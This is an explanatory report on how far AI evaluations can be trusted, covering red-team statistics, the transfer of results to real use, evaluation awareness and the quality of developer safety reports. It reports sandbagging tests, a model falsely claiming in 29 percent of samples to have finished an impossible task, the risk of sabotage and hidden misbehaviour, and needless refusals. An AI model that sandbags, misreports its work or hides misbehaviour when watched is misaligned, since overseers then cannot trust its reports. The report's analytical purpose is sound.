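An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. The number of past failures is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Suppose they had stopped after five hours and 300 failed prompts. The formula would have given an upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate, although the testers were an hour away from an attack that always worked.

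Kaur's solution is to count the whole campaign as one attempt. An independent repetition starts over with a different tester or random seed and carries nothing over from the last campaign. By the same formula, one clean campaign gives an upper bound of 95 percent, and five give 45 percent. Lowering the bound to 5 percent would take 59 clean campaigns, or 354 hours of expert work at six hours each.

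### Kaur's limit on what red-teaming can prove

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. The analysis compares two hypotheses: the system has an elevated harm rate *p*, or it has an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. The strength of a clean result is the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 shifts the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate. Kaur calculates how many clean, independent prompts an evaluator needs when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

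| Elevated harm rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01 percent | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001 percent | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives two theorems from this formula. Together they show that, for any maximum number of prompts, a large enough clean test provides the required evidence for rates of harmful replies above a certain boundary, but no test within the maximum can do so for rates below it, however varied its prompts are. With at most 100,000 prompts and a required twofold shift, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful replies per 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest ones.

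The mathematics is correct, and Kaur calls it elementary. But the limit in the second theorem depends on the evaluator's budget. An evaluator who could run a million prompts would lower the boundary tenfold, and automated testing might make that affordable. Writing a million prompts different enough to count as independent would probably be harder.

Kaur's most surprising claim, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, needs qualification. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 percent, both results favour the acceptable rate, a clean result by about 14 to 1 and a single harmful reply by about 7 to 1. A single harmful reply favours the acceptable rate because that rate would produce two or three harmful replies on average, while the elevated rate would produce about five.

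Kaur acknowledges this reversal in the paper but omits it from the abstract, which says that the clean result outweighs the failure. With 520 prompts, the elevated rate must be between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent for a failure to count against the system and still be weaker evidence than a clean result. One confirmed failure is enough to refute a claim that attackers can't obtain some dangerous output at all, but Kaur treats that as a separate question.

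Suppose a skilled red team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Its campaign against a new system is then one ninth as likely to fail if the system is unsafe (10 percent) as if it is acceptable (90 percent), so a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward acceptable. Kaur estimates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If the team instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable systems, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success rate does not prove that a test is good.

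Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure the real ones. To do that, the team would need to attack a positive control, a system known to have the weakness, under the same protocol. Kaur reports that developers often build such systems but almost never publish how often testers break them.

A few campaigns against the control would not measure the team's success rate precisely enough. If the team breaks the control in nine of ten campaigns, the 95 percent interval for that rate is about 55 to almost 100 percent. If the true rate were 55 percent, a failed campaign against the new system would only double the odds that the system is acceptable, even if the team's success rate against acceptable systems were exactly 10 percent.

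### Why a bounded claim can still be useful

A clean result is still useful, because a decision rarely requires proof that no attack exists. The airline could recruit 300 people who resemble its customers and give each of them up to ten attempts to obtain a stranger's itinerary. Each person counts as one trial, so they can adapt freely between attempts. If they work separately and all fail, the airline can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of such people would succeed. If it expects 2,000 customers a year to try, it can expect at most about 20 successes, and weigh those against the cost of stricter identity checks.

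This claim doesn't cover professional hackers, for whom the airline would need a different test. It could stop being true of ordinary customers if an expert published a working attack that anyone could copy. A test of unskilled attackers should therefore let them use attacks that are already public.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The regulator then needs the odds to shift a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent.

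To make a bounded claim, evaluators must also be able to describe the adversary. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that misuse by people may be easier to evaluate than the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Evaluators can at least estimate the skills and money of a criminal group.

### The tester's skill, and what a standard can cover

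Successful attacks are much easier to reproduce than failed ones. Others can rerun a successful attack on the same configuration and count how often it works, but when a team finds nothing, the system may be robust or the team may have lacked skill. According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, a newsletter article, the US standards agency NIST similarly cautions that the quality of red-team findings depends on the team's expertise and composition.

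Reports need to describe the testers as well as the test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes asking how many testers come from outside the developer, what blind spots the team may have, which tools it uses and whether others could reproduce the exercise. Even skilled teams can share a blind spot. For example, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing uses only English. It also notes that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming.

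A standard could cover all five choices in the airline's protocol, along with the grader and the format of the logs. It could also require each team to attack a positive control first, much as PCAST wanted forensic examiners to be tested on samples with known answers. But it can't prescribe how to invent a new attack. A fixed list of attacks is easy to repeat, but developers can train their systems to block those specific attacks.

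OpenAI confirmed that the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked the jailbreaks from its own campaigns. This checked known weaknesses but didn't measure how well the system would resist a new attack.

Evaluators could therefore split red-teaming into two parts. They would first run a fixed set of attacks with equal budgets, which would allow comparisons between systems and versions. Several expert teams would then search freely for a set number of hours, without sharing notes. If one team succeeds and four fail, averaging their results would hide the success, which matters most because a real attacker needs only one attack that works.

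## Whether test results carry over to the conditions of use

Even when an evaluator tests the right system with sensible settings and a working grader, the score measures only how the system did on the test's questions under the test's conditions. In use, the system may face different people, harder requests and longer conversations. The operator may choose another threshold, or have staff check outputs that nobody checked during the test.

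OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 show how much such differences can matter. In a set of difficult conversations, 17.8 percent of the model's replies broke the company's harassment policy. Its estimate for ordinary traffic, mentioned earlier, was 0.056 percent, about 300 times lower. OpenAI built the difficult set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The set is good for tracking improvement between versions, but anyone who applied its error rate to ordinary traffic would greatly overestimate how often users see such replies.

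### When the mix of queries changes

Part of this problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose a system answers 95 percent of easy queries and 50 percent of hard ones correctly. On a test with 80 percent easy queries, its score is:

0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 50 = 86 percent

If only 30 percent of the queries in a deployment are easy, its accuracy there is:

0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 50 = 63.5 percent

Both figures are correct for the same system. A customer needs the accuracy for each kind of query, not just the 86 percent, to repeat the calculation with their own mix.

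This reweighting is justified if the system's accuracy on each kind of query is the same in the deployment as in the test. Often it isn't, because "hard" covers different queries in each. If the hard test queries were long calculations and the hard customer queries are vague complaints, the 50 percent is weak evidence of how accurately the system handles the complaints. Reweighting also requires knowing the customer's mix of queries, ideally from a random sample of real ones.

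The test must also include enough queries of each kind. A test of 100 queries with this mix has only 20 hard ones. If the system gets ten of them right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on hard queries is about 27 to 73 percent. The estimate for the deployment could then range from 48 to 79 percent, even if the figure for easy queries is exact.

Reweighting the test results cannot correct for a kind of query that the test left out. If a tenth of customers' queries are of that kind and the rest follow the 30/70 mix, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57 percent, if the system gets all of those queries wrong, to 67 percent, if it gets them all right.

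### When people use the model

Reweighting can't correct for the difference between a model answering alone and a person answering with its help. Most benchmarks give the model the whole question and grade its reply. In use, a person chooses what to tell the model, reads the reply and decides what to do.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that measured the difference for medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, from a set of ten, in which someone develops symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, any source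 they would normally use.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9 percent | 56.3 percent |
| People using one of the models | Less than 34.5 percent | Less than 44.2 percent |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Their conversations suggest this was because they often left out details the model needed and did not always use its correct suggestions.

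The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have been less careful than someone who is really ill. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The size of the gap today is therefore uncertain, but the trial shows that a model can score 95 percent when tested alone and still give its users no measurable benefit.

Other users may gain a lot from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students, most of them several years into their studies. Students with access to a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. On one case, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Medical students probably know better than the general public which symptoms to mention and which suggestions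 to take seriously. But the two trials also used different cases and models, so training may not explain the whole difference in results.

To find out how well people do with a system, an evaluator has to test people using it, because what the model and the people can each do alone doesn't reliably predict the result. *ChatBench* (2025) tested this on benchmark questions. People with a model often scored higher than people alone but lower than the model alone. The model's own accuracy on a question correlated only weakly with how much it helped people on that question (0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether people first tried the question themselves). Combining the accuracy of the model alone with that of people alone gave a correlation with users' accuracy of between 0.55 and 0.63, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

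### Thresholds in police facial recognition

The operator's settings can change a result just as much. British police forces can take a face from, say, a doorbell camera and search for it among about 19 million custody photographs. The software lists the most similar faces, and a threshold can exclude those that aren't similar enough.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test the laboratory ran for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on this software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. Some searches were for volunteers in the database, whom the software should have found. The rest were for volunteers who were not in it, so any face above the threshold was a false match. The last three columns show how often a search for an absent volunteer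 returned at least one false match.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | False match, white men | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| 0.85 | 97.4 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.0 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 0.80 | 99.0 percent | 2.7 percent | 0.0 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 0.75 | 99.5 percent | 13.1 percent | 1.6 percent | 38.5 percent |
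| 0.70 | 99.8 percent | 32.6 percent | 8.4 percent | 71.6 percent |

An evaluator who tested only at a threshold of 0.90 could truthfully report that no group had any false matches. At 0.70, searches for Black women produced false matches more than eight times as often as searches for white men. Groups also differed at 0.90, where the software found the right person in 99.0 percent of searches for Asian men but only 83.0 percent for Black men. The figures for Black women are imprecise because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the 9.9 percent at 0.80 has a standard error of 2.6 points.

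A false match harms someone in the database who resembles the suspect, usually a person of the same ethnicity and sex.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test does not give the threshold that the police use, but it says the software finds the right person "over 99%" of the time at that setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate at thresholds of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches were large.

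The police had tried a higher match threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces lobbied against it because it produced fewer potential suspects, and that police chiefs reversed the change after a month. According to police documents cited in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56 to 14 percent. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 searches with potential matches to 3,500.

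It is hard to say whether the forces were right. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8 percent of the correct matches. So either most of the results that disappeared were false, or a high threshold loses many more correct matches with real police images. The test can't show which explanation is correct, because its images were better than those the police often have. The volunteers' faces were in focus, fully visible and large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory notes that scores change with image quality, so the police may have to adjust the threshold.

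The police also search about 106 times as many photographs as the laboratory did, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory's false match rate therefore doesn't simply carry over to police searches. If every photograph had the same independent chance of producing a false match, the rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19 percent. This is only a rough indication, because photographs aren't independent and the police database has a different mix of people.

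The National Physical Laboratory used reweighting to correct for one difference between its test and police use. Its volunteers were spread fairly evenly across ethnic groups and the two sexes, unlike the people the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, the chance that a search returns at least one false match was 34 percent with an even mix, 15 percent with the ethnic mix of the census, and 13 percent with the mix of people the police arrest.

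The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the overall list of false matches, but the reweighting leaves each group's risk per search unchanged. Black women make up about 1 percent of the arrests used as weights but account for 9 percent of the top false matches in the reweighted results. The calculation also assumes that the faces police search for resemble the people they arrest, and it still uses the evenly mixed database.

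Finally, the test ends with the software's list, whereas in practice a trained operator and an investigating officer have to review every potential match. The Home Office says this review is the safeguard against wrongful investigations. The review may work well, but the laboratory did not test it, so its figures can't show how many false matches remain afterwards. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and has bought a new algorithm that it says can run "at settings with no significant demographic variation". That result, like the old ones, will apply only if forces use those settings.

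In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, adds that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Hiring audits with other employers' data

New York City requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or staff to have them audited for bias each year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

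impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. The law sets no threshold for this ratio, though US employment lawyers often treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules in 2023 that let the auditor pool past data from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling makes sense for a new customer, which has no data, and for small employers with few applicants from some groups. But the pooled ratio may differ greatly from the ratio at any one employer.

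Suppose a large employer and a small one both use the tool, and an auditor combines their data.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 450 of 900 (50 percent) | 450 of 900 (50 percent) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 20 of 100 (20 percent) | 40 of 100 (40 percent) | 0.50 |
| Pooled data | 470 of 1,000 (47 percent) | 490 of 1,000 (49 percent) | 0.96 |

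The rules allow the small employer to publish the pooled ratio of 0.96, although its own tool selects women half as often as men. The auditor's arithmetic is correct, but an applicant to this employer would learn almost nothing from the result. The two employers' ratios may differ because they recruit for different jobs, attract different applicants or set different cut-off scores. A simple improvement would be to publish each employer's own ratio beside the pooled one wherever there are enough applicants.

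### Incident counts and the evaluation contract

After a system is released, evaluators can study its real use instead of predicting it. These data come from the right conditions by definition, but they can still mislead if collected for another purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

In California, companies that tested self-driving cars had to report disengagements, meaning times when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. A company that tells its safety drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless one. The US road safety regulator collects crash reports nationwide, but several reports may describe the same crash, companies differ in how much they learn about crashes, and the reports don't include miles driven.

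Crash counts can't show whose cars are safer without those miles, which measure the cars' exposure. In an invented example, the answer can change twice.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban roads | 25 crashes in 5 million miles (5 per million) | 4 crashes in 1 million miles (4 per million) |
| City streets | 25 crashes in 1 million miles (25 per million) | 20 crashes in 1 million miles (20 per million) |
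| All roads | 50 crashes in 6 million miles (8.3 per million) | 24 crashes in 2 million miles (12 per million) |

Company A has about twice as many crashes as Company B. B's cars crash less often per mile on both kinds of road, but B's overall rate is higher, only because it drives half of its miles in cities. With so few crashes, chance could explain the differences within each kind of road, but the reversal would occur in the same way with a hundred times as many crashes.

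For some fleets, there are data on miles driven as well as crashes. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, which compared the crashes with constructed benchmarks for human drivers. This is much stronger evidence than a count of crashes alone, but its value depends on how well the benchmarks match Waymo's cities, roads and conditions. The mileage is also far too small to assess fatal crashes, which US drivers have roughly once per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule that applies to clean red-team results, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower rate.

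Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions behind a comparison before anyone interprets the data. The last column applies its five requirements to the airline from the earlier example. Here the airline wants to claim that its assistant reveals fewer passengers' details than a competitor's, but it has only the two companies' complaint counts.

| Possible mismatch | What the contract must state | For the airline's claim |
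|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability in question, and why the measured event represents it | Passengers complain only about leaks that they notice. |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities for the event | The count needs the number of attempts to get someone else's details. |
| Domain | The users and conditions that the claim covers | The competitor may serve other countries and languages. |
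| Capture | How events get recorded and classified | One airline may log a leak as a privacy complaint and the other as a booking error. |
| Governance | Who holds the data, chose the comparison and can check it | Each airline controls its own logs. |

The contract has to begin with the claim because some data can't be recovered later. If the airline never records how many people try to get a stranger's itinerary, nobody can calculate the rate afterwards. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers to plan this record-keeping before a system goes live.

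The contract is presented as a concept, without a worked protocol, and its only detailed case is driving. A mile is a natural unit of exposure for a car. The right unit for a chatbot is less clear, because counting by user, conversation or message could each give a different ranking. Incident reports are useful even without a measure of exposure, since a single leak can reveal a fault that the airline needs to fix.

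### When a model recognises the test

A language model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get a good score that doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In one test, the model had a reason to score below 50 percent, because a high score could lead to unwelcome consequences, such as the removal of some of its knowledge. It answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly, so there was no sign of sandbagging.

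But in 52 percent of the samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Sometimes the model called the test a sandbagging evaluation. In the counterfactual samples, which had no incentive to score badly, the share was 0 percent. This contrast suggests that the story about the consequences of a high score made the model suspect a test.

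The model almost always answered correctly in this test, whether or not it mentioned suspecting one. Only 0.4 percent of all answers were wrong, so even if every error came from the 48 percent of samples without signs of suspicion, the error rate there would be under 1 percent. The result therefore does not show that the model answered correctly because it suspected a test, since those samples should then have contained more deliberate errors.

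However, Apollo could count only the suspicions that the model wrote down. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share could be higher than 52 percent, and the 0 percent isn't proof that the model took the other samples for real use. The test is therefore some evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, but much weaker evidence than the 99.6 percent score suggests. OpenAI similarly calls the score reassuring but treats the model's awareness of being tested as a reason not to read too much into it.

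Awareness of being tested also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On another of Apollo's tasks, GPT-5.5 claimed in 29 percent of samples to have completed an impossible programming task, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, since a model that suspects a test has a reason to look good. But a model might also misbehave because it thinks the scenario is fictional.

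METR (2026) raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour and evaluation awareness might have weakened them. After a second version of the report in March, METR again asked for a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

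An evaluator could measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by adding or removing clues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. A change in behaviour would show that awareness matters, but finding no change wouldn't rule out an effect, because the model may have detected a clue that the evaluator overlooked.

### Tests on real conversations

One remedy is to take test material from real use. To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary traffic, OpenAI has it rewrite the last reply in old, de-identified conversations. The model then sees the kind of prompts that real users write and has fewer clues that it is being tested.

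OpenAI checks this method by also applying it to the older model. If GPT-5.4 rewrites its own replies to the same conversations, the rate of bad replies should match the original rate. It doesn't always match, so the company knows its estimates are biased. Removing personal details can also cause errors, and OpenAI suspects it led the automated grader to wrongly count some replies as fabricated facts. In earlier research, the method could predict whether a new model would be much worse than the old one, so it is more useful for warning of large declines than for estimating exact rates.

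The method also leaves out the new model's effect on the conversation, because every message before the last reply comes from an exchange with the older model. If the new model is more flattering, users might confide more in it over twenty messages, but rewriting only the final reply can't show this.

Even real traffic represents only the deployment it comes from. OpenAI considers the results from its employees' coding sessions most useful for judging the risk of internal use, because outside customers use the model differently. Real traffic also becomes outdated quickly as people find new uses, and usually only the developer has it.

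### Simulated conversations

Evaluators can test how a model behaves over a whole conversation by having another model play the user, as Anthropic recommended in a research post of 13 November 2026. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message well but "respond inappropriately by the fifth".

*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes an example from the post in which a user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and gradually collects what they need for a romance scam. No single question looks harmful, so Anthropic grades the entire conversation and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate. Anthropic also recommends measuring needless refusals, because a model that refuses every question about suicide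 would pass a refusal test but leave people in a crisis without help.

Grading whole conversations instead of individual replies lowers the score, for the same reason that repeated attempts raise an attack success rate. If each reply has an independent 1 percent chance of being inappropriate, 82 percent of 20-reply conversations will have no inappropriate replies. OpenAI also tests GPT-5.5 with simulated users but reports the share of acceptable messages, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from Anthropic's method. Reports that score whole conversations should also state how many replies each conversation contains.

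*CompanionSafe* (2026) isolates the effect of conversation length by testing AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) in 1,300 simulated conversations at each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven turns. The companion model doesn't see what the test is about, but the simulated user has instructions to target a particular weakness. If failures increased from one turn to seven, that would show what persistent pressure can do, but it would be weaker evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Seven turns is also short for a product that people may use for months.

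A simulated user may not behave like a real one. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with simulated patients, and the results did not predict how the human participants failed. The risk is probably greatest for unusual users. *SimAI* (2026) simulates 42 vulnerable people in long conversations to see whether chatbots reinforce delusions or respond badly to suicidal thoughts. Such tests would be hard to repeat with real patients, but *SimAI* cautions that the safety estimates depend on how clinically realistic the simulated people are and how much of the range of real behaviour they cover.

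*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators treat the simulated user as part of the measuring equipment, and specify and validate it before use. The airline could validate its simulated customers by comparing how fifty of them and fifty real customers make the same requests to its assistant. If the real customers leave out their booking numbers and the simulated ones never do, the airline needs to correct the simulation.

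### Tests in the place of use

The most direct remedy is to test the whole application where it will operate. Singapore tried this in 2025 with its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator ran the pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested complete applications, including the documents, instructions and software around the model.

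The participants found they could seldom use existing test data. They had to work out which failures mattered for each application and then create suitable test cases, sometimes with another model's help. The pilot's main report also advises testing intermediate steps as well as the final output. For the airline, this would mean checking whether the assistant had looked up the right booking before it wrote its reply. A test of the reply alone might miss a wrong lookup that happened to do no harm in the case tested.

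A test of this kind needs few assumptions about the deployment, but its result doesn't carry over easily to a different deployment. A hospital that tests its own summarising tool learns little about how the same model would perform in a bank. The organisations in the pilot had volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most to pay for testing and let outsiders examine their systems.

Testing a system where it is used also doesn't show whether people would have done as well without it, unless the test includes a control group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with a control group, involving 103 clusters of clinical officers, health workers who treat patients but aren't doctors. The researchers randomly chose which clusters had a language model's help. Their main analysis covered 9,347 patient visits, after excluding 254 in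 which staff had not followed the protocol and may have used the model in the wrong group.

The model cost about four cents per patient, but the trial that evaluated it had to screen more than 17,000 patients over twelve weeks. Few developers or customers could repeat such a trial for every update. They could reserve it for uses where mistakes are serious, and use cheaper tests to check whether an update has changed anything the trial depended on.

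## What reports and records let an auditor check

Most people who rely on an evaluation see only the published report. An auditor may also get the private records, such as the plan, code, settings, transcripts and grader's marks. The report is often enough to judge whether the conclusion follows from the results, but checking the results usually requires the records.

### Whether company reports support their conclusions

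AI developers test whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and they publish the results to justify releasing it. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though the models often seem to do well on the tests. He also thinks that the companies underestimate their models because they do too little to draw out the models' full abilities during testing, and that outsiders get too little information to tell by how much.

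His examples support the first argument well. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it didn't say what result would have changed this conclusion. For its hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so this is hardly evidence of weakness, yet Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous hacking skills.

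When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it also wrote that one biology benchmark had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that benchmark and didn't mention the earlier warning.

Google DeepMind's hacking results are a weaker example, because Stein-Perlman accepts that the scores were low enough to suggest safety and objects only that the company did not state its thresholds.

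The evidence on elicitation is more mixed, and Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked because public information doesn't allow a systematic comparison. In the clearest example, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. In another example, Google DeepMind's score on an AI research task rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. This changed what the score measured, and the higher figure is realistic only if users can tell which attempt was best.

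OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 answers part of the criticism. In it, OpenAI qualifies its sandbagging result and discloses that AISI could not verify the final safeguards against hacking. But OpenAI justifies releasing the model anyway with little more than an internal advisory group's conclusion, and it gives too little detail about the missing verification for readers to judge how much it matters.

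METR explained its reasoning more fully when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's rather open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice something worse. It also said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This argument is awkward because it leaves unclear what a genuinely safe model would look like in such a test, but METR's readers can see the argument and disagree with it.

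### What the studies of reporting found

Two studies checked reports against a list of what they should contain. The narrower study uses STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test is about, the results that would rule it in or out, and an example question |
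| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, the quality checks, and how well an automatic grader agrees with people or other graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How well people do and how the evaluator measured this, or another comparison |
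| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have refuted it, a forecast, the time available before release, and any disagreements |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. The figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Documentation also varied within OpenAI's report, which at least partly met only 8 of 22 criteria for another test.

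Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the overall count is out of 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one company, including 8 that were met fully, so much of the information missing from one company's report is of a kind that a competitor already publishes. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete result that would have refuted its conclusion.

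Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much one missing item can matter. Google DeepMind compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and perhaps level on the other three. (On one test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison is too favourable to the model.)

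The question format OpenAI used for a virology test hid o3's improvement over the older o1. The models had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged the difference at the time.

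Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM, and all three reports came out before it existed. They chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. The counts give every criterion equal weight, though a missing model version makes a result much harder to apply than a missing forecast does.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025. They scored the information each report gave about an evaluation's context and technical details, with each item receiving 0 for none, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive information.

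| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators carried it out | 1.15 |
| Review of the work and ways to correct it | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Their access to the system, computing power and time | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid, and their conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The last score makes the reporting look better than it was. Only three reports had any such information, and it mostly concerned the people recruited for human baselines, not the evaluators. No report specified which changes to the system would make its results obsolete. Documentation also varied within Google DeepMind, where four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 across all the items in the study.

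These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. An evaluator can get full marks for review by reporting that nobody reviewed the evaluation and justifying this. But outsiders need the missing context to interpret a result. For example, a red team finding nothing means much more after two months with full access than after two days with a filtered chatbot.

### NIST's guidance and what a reader needs

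The US standards agency NIST released a first draft of its guidance for benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment recommends that NIST make transcripts a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It also recommends that evaluators report how results vary between runs. A total score doesn't show whether a system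 that succeeds 70 percent of the time always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably. Consistent failures are easier to fix or work around.

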